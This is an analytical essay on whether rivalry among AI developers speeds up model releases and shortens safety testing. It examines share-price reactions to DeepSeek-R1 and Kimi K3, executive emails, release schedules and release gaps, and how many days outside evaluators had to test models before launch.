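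These numbers don't apply to OpenAI or Google. Wen and Guo wanted to study companies that use AI language for prestige, so they left out software and IT service companies, whose main business includes AI. A furniture maker can mention AI in its annual report for years without anyone checking, but when a frontier developer claims that its next model will be better, customers can try it within months. Frontier developers also spend enormous sums on computing power, so the question for them is whether a rival made them spend more or sooner.

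The finding about companies short of money may be more relevant. OpenAI depends on outside investors and has an incentive to tell them what they want to hear. But a developer that raises billions by sounding urgent will probably spend most of it on chips and staff, so even exaggerated statements could lead to real investment later.

### Share prices after DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market's response to R1 with its response to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Both were Chinese models close to the frontier, but only R1 was very cheap. DeepSeek charged less than 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview, while Moonshot charged about half as much for K3 as OpenAI charged for its best model at the time.

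For R1, Taboga measured the change from the close on Friday, January 24, 2025, to the close on Monday, January 27. For K3, he measured from the close on July 15 to the close on July 17.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
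| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese developer) | not available | −17.1% |

These are raw price changes, without the adjustment for the wider market that an event study normally makes. As a rough check, suppose that Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the Nasdaq 100. The index alone would then explain a fall of 6% after R1, leaving 11% unexplained. After K3, the same assumption predicts a fall of 6.2%, more than Nvidia actually lost. So R1 seems to have brought bad news for Nvidia in particular, while K3 may not have. (Nvidia is itself a large part of the index, so this is only approximate.)

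Other news moved prices on the same days. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these causes. He warns that the figures aren't upper limits on the effect of the models, because good news elsewhere may have offset part of the fall they caused.

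The delay after R1 is odd, because DeepSeek's claims were already public. Drawing on market commentary, Taboga attributes it to the time it took for outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity to circulate. That is plausible, since few investors can judge a technical paper, and it took some days to see that engineers and ordinary users were impressed. By July 2026, investors had been through this once, and they reacted to K3 almost immediately. But Taboga chose the dates for R1 by looking at when prices fell, so he is more likely to have included a fall with some other cause.

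The most common explanation of Nvidia's fall is that investors began to expect lower demand for its chips. DeepSeek's training cost figure of under $6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was still far below outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If developers could match those models for so much less, they might not need all the chips they were planning to buy. K3 came with no similar cost claim, and the heaviest losses in Taboga's table fell on Chinese developers with competing models. This supports the view that R1's low cost worried chip investors more than its Chinese origin did. Alternatively, investors who sold Nvidia in 2025 may have watched its business keep growing and decided not to repeat the mistake.

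Investors therefore did not expect American companies to answer R1 by buying many more chips. If they had, Nvidia's shares should have risen. Nvidia's revenue did nearly double, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga thinks cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, weekly use grew about fourteenfold in the year after R1, though some of that growth may reflect the popularity of OpenRouter itself.

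Even the size of Nvidia's fall doesn't reveal how many fewer chips investors expected it to sell. In the simplest model, a share is worth all its future profits, discounted because investors have to wait for them and might not get them:

price = profit₁/(1 + r) + profit₂/(1 + r)² + profit₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here profit₁ is next year's expected profit per share, and r is the yearly return investors demand. If a company is expected to earn $1 per share every year forever and r is 10%, the share is worth $10. If bad news makes investors less certain and they demand 12%, the price falls 17% to $8.33, even though expected profit hasn't changed. Real investors probably changed their minds about both profits and risk.

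Profit and the speed of development can also move in opposite directions. If K3 forces Zhipu to cut its prices and release its next model early, Zhipu will develop AI faster but earn less, and its shares should fall. If two developers merge and slow down, their shares may rise. The developers whose speed matters most may not have publicly traded shares, as was true of OpenAI and DeepSeek in January 2025. By July 2026, traders on cryptocurrency exchanges could bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and those contracts fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively after K3. Taboga cautions that such markets may have few participants and provide little information.

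### Emails and court exhibits

Lawsuits have made public some private messages between executives. On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates an email about Google's lead in AI, titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*. Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of earlier work by Google and OpenAI, but became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models.

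Scott's example was Google's language model BERT. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its computers were inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning.

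Nadella replied the same day, copying the chief financial officer, Amy Hood. He called it a "very good email" that explained "why I want us to do this", and added that Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reported that the public learned of the email only in 2024, through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

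The email is much stronger evidence of motive than a public remark, because Scott was writing to the people who would decide, before they decided, and he described a specific weakness that made his own company look bad. But it doesn't prove that fear of Google caused the investment. Nadella's words suggest that he already wanted the deal and was glad to have a good argument for it. As the executive responsible for technology, Scott also had an interest in persuading his superiors to spend more on it. Most of the email is still blacked out, including the text around these passages.

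Other documents show other motives for the same investment. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them, many from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In early 2018, Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Microsoft's cloud service. Hood expected most of the money from the 2019 deal to come from selling computing power. Nadella testified that he and Scott had come to think OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than other approaches, while Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Fear of Google was probably one of several reasons, but the documents don't show how much it mattered.

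The email also shows that Microsoft was reacting to a rival more than three years before ChatGPT. That reaction is part of the pre-trend for 2022, so anyone who treats ChatGPT as the start of the race will count some results of Microsoft's earlier decision as effects of ChatGPT.

Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023 in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to GeekWire. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that year that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify a further investment of up to $10 billion. ChatGPT may have made the deal larger or more certain, but it didn't start the talks. Microsoft also had an ordinary profit motive. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns from its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft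 Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

Private messages can also help distinguish fear of a rival from customer demand. In January 2023, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman replied that the "only real reason for rushing" was that OpenAI had run out of capacity and was giving users a bad experience. It had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In this case, demand seems to explain the hurry. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, so Altman had a reason to stress the shortage to Nadella.

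Lawyers choose which documents to file based on what will help them win. GeekWire notes that the exhibits from Musk's case are a partial record, selected to support his claims. Emails about routine planning would be just as informative about why Microsoft invested, but nobody has a reason to show them to a jury.

In October 2023, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, told a researcher that "our goal needs to be GPT-4" and that Meta had to learn to "win this race". The message, which came out in a copyright case and appears in Slashdot's *'Mistral is Peanuts For Us'*, is good evidence that a rival's model set the target for Meta's next one. Al-Dahle also wrote that 64,000 GPUs, the processors used to train such models, were "coming", so Meta had evidently arranged to get them before he sent the message. To tell whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 prompted the purchase, one would need to know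 when Meta placed the order and what it had previously planned to buy.

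## Release dates against earlier schedules

Launch dates are public, and companies sometimes announce them in advance, so they suit the comparison of a plan with what followed. With an allowance for the company's usual lateness, the calculation is:

days gained = (announced date + usual delay) − actual date

Suppose a developer promises a model for June 1 and normally runs ten days late. A rival's breakthrough comes in May, and the developer releases on June 1. The release is on schedule, but it probably came ten days earlier than it otherwise would have. Real announcements usually give vaguer dates, so the estimate of time gained is a range.

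### The chatbots of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not said publicly when they would release their chatbots, so for the first episode analysts have to rely on later accounts of what each company intended.

OpenAI reportedly rushed ChatGPT's release because it feared that a rival would launch first. If so, competition was already affecting release dates before the launch that people treat as the start of the race. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4 to release a chatbot, its fear of rivals brought the chatbot's release forward by about three and a half months, but with an older model.

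Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers a reason for hurrying before a rival has done anything. The paper is a preliminary draft without peer review. In its model, two developers start work at the same time, and one that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

As in Hill and Stein's model of scientists racing to publish, quality q(t) rises with time, but more and more slowly, and e^(−rt) discounts later income at a rate r. Here v is the value of that quality to customers, and s is the developer's share of the market, which is α (more than half) for whoever releases first and 1 − α for the other.

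A developer without a rival would keep working until another year's improvement added less, in percentage terms, than the discount rate. Call that date T. With a rival, each developer is tempted to release just before the other, and this pushes the date back towards the start. It stops at t*, where going first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and following at T. If value simply equals quality, that means

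e^(−rt*) × q(t*) × α = e^(−rT) × q(T) × (1 − α)

For example, suppose quality after t years of development is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t) and the discount rate is 10%. A developer on its own would work for 2.4 years and reach 91% of the maximum quality. If the first to release gets 60% of the market, t* is about 0.72 years and quality reaches only 51% of the maximum. Nobody knows the real rates, but even a modest advantage from releasing first can shorten development a great deal.

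In Qi's model, however, once one developer has released, the other gains nothing by rushing, so its best choice is to wait until T. Fear of coming second would then speed up releases before a rival's breakthrough but not after it. This fits the account of ChatGPT better than it fits Google's reply. In real markets, though, a developer that has fallen behind still has some reason to hurry, because customers can switch chatbots in minutes and it could still be first with the next model.

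There is no clear sign that OpenAI released GPT-4 early. The six months of safety work after its training would have ended in about February 2023, and OpenAI released the model on March 14. But OpenAI described the six months afterwards, so the figure shows how long the work took, and the original plan may have been longer.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. The closest evidence of an earlier schedule is Pichai's 2025 remark that Google would have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, Bard came out about when it would have without ChatGPT, but if he meant a few months after Bard's, it came out that much earlier.

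Google already had LaMDA, so only the date of a public launch moved. Its models took much longer to catch up with GPT-4. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, scores 115. The first Google model in Epoch's table to beat GPT-4 is the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, released fourteen months after GPT-4, though the table leaves out Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier and larger model.

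Anthropic reportedly had a version of Claude in 2022 and held it back. Segreto's *The Release Clock* dates the first public version to March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. If Anthropic was waiting because it didn't want to start a race, ChatGPT removed that reason, and this may be the release that ChatGPT moved the most. Customers got access sooner, but the model already existed, so any effect on later versions of Claude would have to come through the money and users that the launch brought in.

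### o3-mini

R1's effect on o3-mini is much easier to check, because Altman twice gave a release date for o3-mini before DeepSeek released R1. Willison (2024) recorded the first date in *Live blog* during OpenAI's December announcement. Windows Central reprinted the second, from a January 17 post in which Altman also wrote that OpenAI had finalized a version of the model. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* covers the posts that followed.

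| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 20, 2024 | Altman says OpenAI plans to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" and the full o3 shortly after |
| January 17, 2025 | Altman says o3-mini will come out in about "a couple of weeks" |
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 23 | Altman says that people who use ChatGPT for free will get o3-mini |
| January 26 | Altman promises subscribers to ChatGPT Plus 100 o3-mini queries a day |
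| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, and Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
| January 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini |

OpenAI released the model on January 31, two weeks after January 17, so on the most literal reading it gained no time. Wired's sources said the model came early, while OpenAI's spokesperson said the end of January had been the goal. *Reasoning in High Gear*, a report on the launch, also notes OpenAI's position that it had kept to its original schedule.

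Both accounts could be true. If OpenAI's internal date was Tuesday, February 4, staff who had to be ready on Friday would say the launch came early, and a spokesperson could still say the company had aimed for around the end of January. BGR, writing that week, expected the model on Thursday or Friday and thought even the following week would fit OpenAI's plan. If "a couple of weeks" could mean three, the latest date that fits is February 7. The public record is therefore consistent with OpenAI having moved the launch up by anywhere from zero to seven days.

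The range gets wider if OpenAI usually runs late. Altman had said that the full o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, but Epoch dates its release to April 16, 75 days after o3-mini. OpenAI might well have let o3-mini slip too, in which case launching it on time could have taken extra effort. Any such delay would probably have been short, though, because OpenAI had a final version three days before R1 came out and little except the launch itself could still go wrong. Two weeks seems a generous upper limit for the delay.

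The delay to o3 counts against the view that R1 made OpenAI speed up all its releases, since o3 was the stronger model and the better answer to DeepSeek. But *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that OpenAI launched deep research, a research agent based on o3, within days of o3-mini. Some customers could therefore use o3's abilities through it in February. OpenAI may have put its effort there and let the model's own release wait.

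Releasing o3-mini even a full week early would have done little to advance the frontier. It scores 141.5 on Epoch's index, ahead of R1 at 139.7 but behind o1, which OpenAI had released in December, at 142.7. o3-mini's advantages were speed and price.

### GPT-5.2 and the second "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. On December 1, Altman sent the "code red" memo, which delayed work on AI agents as well as advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Some reports said OpenAI had moved the release up because of Gemini 3.

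OpenAI denied this. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months" and that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives added that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn points out that OpenAI must have completed it before the memo.

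That is probably right, since GPT-5.2 arrived in the week the memo had promised a new model. But the memo came 13 days after Gemini 3, so a model that was ready before the memo could still have been a response to Google. If "several weeks" of customer testing meant three, testing began on November 20, two days after Gemini 3 came out, but if it meant five, testing began well before Gemini 3. Testing also doesn't determine the launch date. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* notes that a company chooses when to release a model, however long it has been working on it.

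Simo also said that OpenAI works on several versions at a time, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). She meant this as evidence that OpenAI had not rushed. It also shows how a company can respond to a rival within weeks without speeding up development, because one of the several models in progress is usually almost ready.

OpenAI hadn't announced a date for GPT-5.2, so the next best baseline is its own habit. By the dates in Epoch's table, these are the gaps between its main releases from GPT-5 onwards:

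| Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | 77 |

After a gap of 98 days, one of 28 looks rushed. But OpenAI took 28 days again between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, after the code red was due to end. (Altman had said that Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than he feared and that he expected to lift the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.)

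If a company releases one model early and the next on its original date, the gap before the early model should be short and the gap after it long. The table shows this pattern around GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had released it two weeks later, both gaps would have been 42 days. But the gaps in the table vary so much that the pattern could easily be chance. If OpenAI always meant to release GPT-5.2 before the end of the year, the release was at most 20 days early, and it may not have been early at all.

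If OpenAI released GPT-5.2 earlier than planned, it did so by delaying other products. In addition to the work it postponed in the memo, OpenAI moved "adult mode", which it had promised for December, to the first quarter of 2026. Axios gives a separate reason for that delay: OpenAI was still working on how to tell teenagers from adults.

The code red is still better evidence of reallocation than anything in the o3-mini case, and fear of a rival is a more likely motive for it than growing demand. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* links the memo to a fall in ChatGPT's traffic, which would have given a company concerned only with serving its existing demand less reason to hurry.

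### How often new models come out

When no company has announced a release date, analysts often look at the time between releases instead. They argue that if rivals push each other to hurry, the gaps between models should shrink after a breakthrough. One way to test this is to count only models that beat every earlier model. The table lists the models that did so on Epoch's index from GPT-4 to June 2026.

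| Model | Release date | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 104 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 16 |
| o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | 55 |
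| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 47 |

Epoch's table starts in February 2023, so it doesn't show the trend before ChatGPT's release. It then has a gap of almost a year between records, while Google and others were supposedly rushing to respond. They may well have been rushing, but they started so far behind GPT-4 that none of their models set a record. The length of a lead depends on both how far ahead the leader was and how hard its rivals worked.

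R1 set no record either. It came out during the 104-day gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was slightly longer than the previous gap of 96 days. OpenAI took 120 days to beat its own o1. The next gap was only 16 days, but OpenAI had already announced o3 in December, so the short gap is better evidence of when Google finished Gemini 2.5 Pro than of any effect from R1.

The average gap fell from 58 days for the five gaps before the one containing R1 to 46 days for the five after it, which suggests acceleration, but the median rose from 40 days to 55, which suggests a slowdown. Five gaps on each side are too few to settle which is right, and an analyst could support either conclusion by choosing which statistic to report.

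The gaps between records also depend heavily on how a record is defined. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates, and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point. If a record had to beat the previous one by at least one point, neither GPT-5 Pro nor o3-pro would count, and the two gaps after o3 would be 113 and 103 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In eight of the 17 cases in the table, OpenAI replaced its own model, so at most nine of the changes were between rival companies.

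Another way is to count all the important releases, whether or not they set records. Segreto counted the flagship models of seven developers.

| Period | Releases | Average days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | 8 |

A pooled average like this can fall even if no company speeds up. If three companies each release a model every 90 days, evenly spaced, a model comes out every 30 days. If three more companies enter the market at the same pace, the gap falls to 15 days. If all six then also release a small version of each model on a separate day, the gap falls to seven and a half days, though each company still takes 90 days to produce a new generation.

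Medians have the same problem, and same-day releases make it worse. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and counting them separately adds two gaps of zero days to the list.

New companies explain part of Segreto's trend, but not all of it. The first xAI model in Epoch's table dates from December 2024 and the first from Moonshot AI from July 2025, and both companies are among Segreto's seven. The seven developers made 24 releases in 2025, an average of one per developer about every 106 days. In the first half of 2026, the average was one every 55 days. Unless several of the seven were inactive for much of 2025, the typical developer was releasing flagships more often in 2026.

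Following one company avoids the problem of new entrants. Anthropic is a good choice because it released models steadily before and after R1. Starting from Claude 3 Opus, the gaps between Anthropic models that beat the company's previous best on Epoch's index were 112, 124, 125, 87, 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. R1 came out during the 125-day gap, which ended five weeks later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap was about as long as the two before it, and the gaps began to shrink only afterward.

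Anthropic began to release models more often in 2025, after R1. The change was gradual, which does not fit well with a sudden alarm in January, although a reaction that needed new staff or chips would also take time to show. There are other explanations for the faster pace. Once developers could greatly improve an existing model by reinforcement learning, they no longer had to wait for a new round of pre-training before each release. Anthropic also gave customers smaller improvements more often, at least at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its predecessor by 7.5 points, while the next two records added only 1.2 and 1.4.

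### Changing the product instead of the date

A company can also respond to a rival by changing what it releases. On January 23, three days after R1 came out as a free download, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. His January 17 post had promised the model in ChatGPT and for software developers at the same time, but hadn't mentioned free users.

The timing makes R1 a likely reason for the free access, though OpenAI may have decided on it earlier and announced it when it was useful. For people who didn't pay, free access was probably a bigger change than a launch a few days early, since they might otherwise have waited months for a reasoning model. It did not bring OpenAI's next model closer and may have delayed it, because answering free users' questions takes computing power that could have gone into training.

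On March 31, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in several months. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model on their own computers. OpenAI hadn't released an open model since GPT-2 in 2019, according to *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025). After six years without one, a change of course ten weeks after R1 is hard to explain as a continuation of the existing trend. Altman had also admitted in January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models.

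Goldman's interviews with people in the industry suggest several other reasons. Banks and manufacturers often want to keep their data on their own machines, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's existing models. Meta already had a popular family of open models, Llama, and was about to release Llama 4. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, didn't think the announcement was a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought value was moving from the models to the systems customers build around them, so OpenAI needed to be present there as well. Customers were already pushing for the change, and R1 may have determined when it happened.

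OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, more than six months after R1. The larger scores 140.7 on Epoch's index, one point above the original R1 and two points below o1. GPT-5, which scores 150, came out two days later. The open models gave people something new to download but did not advance the frontier, and making them took staff and computing power that OpenAI could have used for other work. Someone who measures speed by counting releases would still add both to OpenAI's total for that week and conclude that the company was moving faster.

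## Time spent on safety testing

A company can release a model sooner without developing it any faster by testing it for less time. If a developer permanently cuts testing from six months to two weeks, its next model and every later one come out five and a half months earlier, but the time between those releases doesn't change. Shorter testing also makes the developer more likely to miss a dangerous flaw. Hill and Stein found that competition led structural biologists to do lower-quality work, and AI companies in a hurry might similarly test less thoroughly.

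### What to count

Testing time can mean the number of days from when a model is nearly final to its release, or the number of days outside experts have access to it. Other measures are the hours people spend testing the model and the number of tests they run. These measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of two models from the same developer.

| | Older model | Newer model |
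|---|---|---|
| Days from near-final model to release | 90 | 30 |
| Days of access for outside testers | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of work by testers | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Tests run | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The developer waits a third as long before the release and its testers work fewer hours, but outside testers get twice as much time and the number of tests rises tenfold. A critic could accurately cite the first two measures to argue that testing had decreased, while the company could cite the other two to argue that it had increased. The number of tests is probably the easiest measure to inflate, because a computer can run thousands of nearly identical tests overnight.

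OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* says that outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had versions of it from early March, about two and a half months before the launch. But Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a 2024 report that the safety team had little time for its own tests, and that OpenAI sent out launch party invitations before the team had run them. Both accounts may be true, because the red-teamers worked on snapshots from different stages of training, while the safety team may have had to wait for a nearly final model.

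### The Financial Times report

On April 11, 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4. One person said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test of a few days using the same methods would presumably have missed them.

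The sources also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. For instance, OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could misuse its models to develop biological weapons. A proper test requires fine-tuning a version of the model on relevant data to see how dangerous it can become. But OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* similarly says that OpenAI was the only company to promise tests of task-specific versions, and that there was little evidence it had followed through. A developer can skip such a test without changing the number of days it spends on testing.

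OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests, which let it spend less time on them. It also said the versions it gave to testers were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI seems to have accepted that testing had become shorter but disputed that this made it worse.

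Eight sources make it likely that many testers felt rushed. But people who take such complaints to a newspaper are probably unhappier than their colleagues, and testers on other teams may have had more time.

The report is weak evidence that DeepSeek was the cause. The timing fits, but The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to keep up with. Windows Central mentions DeepSeek as an example of the new competition, but doesn't quote any of the testers on it. One person who knew about the testing of o3 gave a different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." If that is right, OpenAI was hurrying to serve its customers and might have done so without R1.

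The comparison also covers too long a period. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023, and o3 in the spring of 2025, so it could have shortened its tests at any point in between. The complaints about GPT-4o suggest that at least some of the change came before R1.

### How long outsiders had each model

More precise dates come from outside evaluators and from system cards, in which developers report a model's safety tests and results. Three evaluators that appear often are METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

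The table relies mostly on miclchen, who had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, search these documents and then spot-checked its answers. A dash means either that the group didn't test the model or that there is no documented duration.

| Model | Release | METR | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | — | — | OpenAI began recruiting experts about 7 months before release; length of access not stated |
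| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | — | — | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | — | — | Red-teamers: about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days | — | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week | — | — |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | — | — |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks | — | — |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks | — | One red team: 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | — | Under 1 week | Apollo: under 1 week |
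| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | — | 8 days | US government: 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | 3 working days | US government: 1 week; Apollo: under 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | — | — | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | — | — | — |

Models marked with a dash were often tested, but no duration was published. The UK institute tested both o3 and GPT-5.5, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and described what OpenAI had given it, but not for how long. The published durations may also be unrepresentative, because developers have more reason to publish long ones and evaluators have more reason to mention short ones.

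OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR wrote of "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Both are longer than the "just days" reported in the Financial Times, but METR tested earlier versions of the model, and testers who needed the final version may well have had only days. METR called its test of o3 relatively short and expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

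The table can't show whether ChatGPT's success shortened testing, because it includes no models from before ChatGPT for comparison. GPT-4 comes closest, since its testing began before ChatGPT's launch and continued afterwards. OpenAI waited another three and a half months after that launch to release GPT-4, while ChatGPT was drawing enormous attention, which would be surprising if ChatGPT's success had made the company rush testing. Almost a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, outside testers still had months to test GPT-4o.

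The table suggests that METR did not suddenly get less testing time after DeepSeek released R1, though OpenAI may have rushed its safety tests in ways that METR's access doesn't show. Four months before R1, METR had only six days with o1-preview and twelve with the smaller o1-mini. In the month after R1, it had about a week each with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It later had about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

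METR could have been given more testing time for reasons specific to METR, such as a closer relationship with OpenAI, while OpenAI's internal teams were losing time. The record before R1 covers only two models, which METR tested in the same two weeks, and that is too little to establish a trend.

The UK institute's testing time with Anthropic's models did fall, from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer to develop. This is the clearest case in the table of too little time for useful results, though it came a year after R1, when Anthropic was releasing new models every two or three months.

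A rival's release probably didn't set the schedule for Opus 4.5 either. The UK institute began testing that model on November 13, 2025, five days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic may have known that a strong Google model was coming, but it could have expected one in almost any month that year.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR received GPT-5 exactly four weeks before its release, which just meets that standard if METR kept its access until then, though its work took three weeks. All other documented testing periods from o1-preview onwards were shorter than four weeks. Outside testing before release has therefore been short since at least September 2024, whether or not a rival had an alarming release that month.

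### GPT-4 as the baseline

Most claims that testing time has collapsed use GPT-4's six months of testing as the baseline, and that may have been exceptional. GPT-4 was far stronger than anything the public had used, and OpenAI was worried enough about starting a race to consider delaying it further. OpenAI didn't treat all its releases this way, even in 2022. According to the account quoted by Willison, many employees who weren't directly involved in ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, didn't notice its launch that November.

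Without GPT-4, the longest testing period in the table is two and a half months, for GPT-4o. The apparent fall to six days for o1-preview came between May and September 2024, long after ChatGPT and before R1. The fall may also not be real, because the GPT-4o figure covers OpenAI's red-teamers and the o1-preview figure covers METR. OpenAI could have given each group as much time with o1-preview as with GPT-4o, and the table would look the same.

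Tests may also be shorter because each new model differs less from the last. A developer that releases one large new model a year might test it for twelve weeks. If it instead releases four updates a year and tests each for three weeks, it does the same amount of testing in total, and each update is closer to a model it has already tested. This is reasonable as long as someone also tests the combined change. If the developer compares each update only with the previous one, small changes can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one without the developer ever running a twelve-week test.

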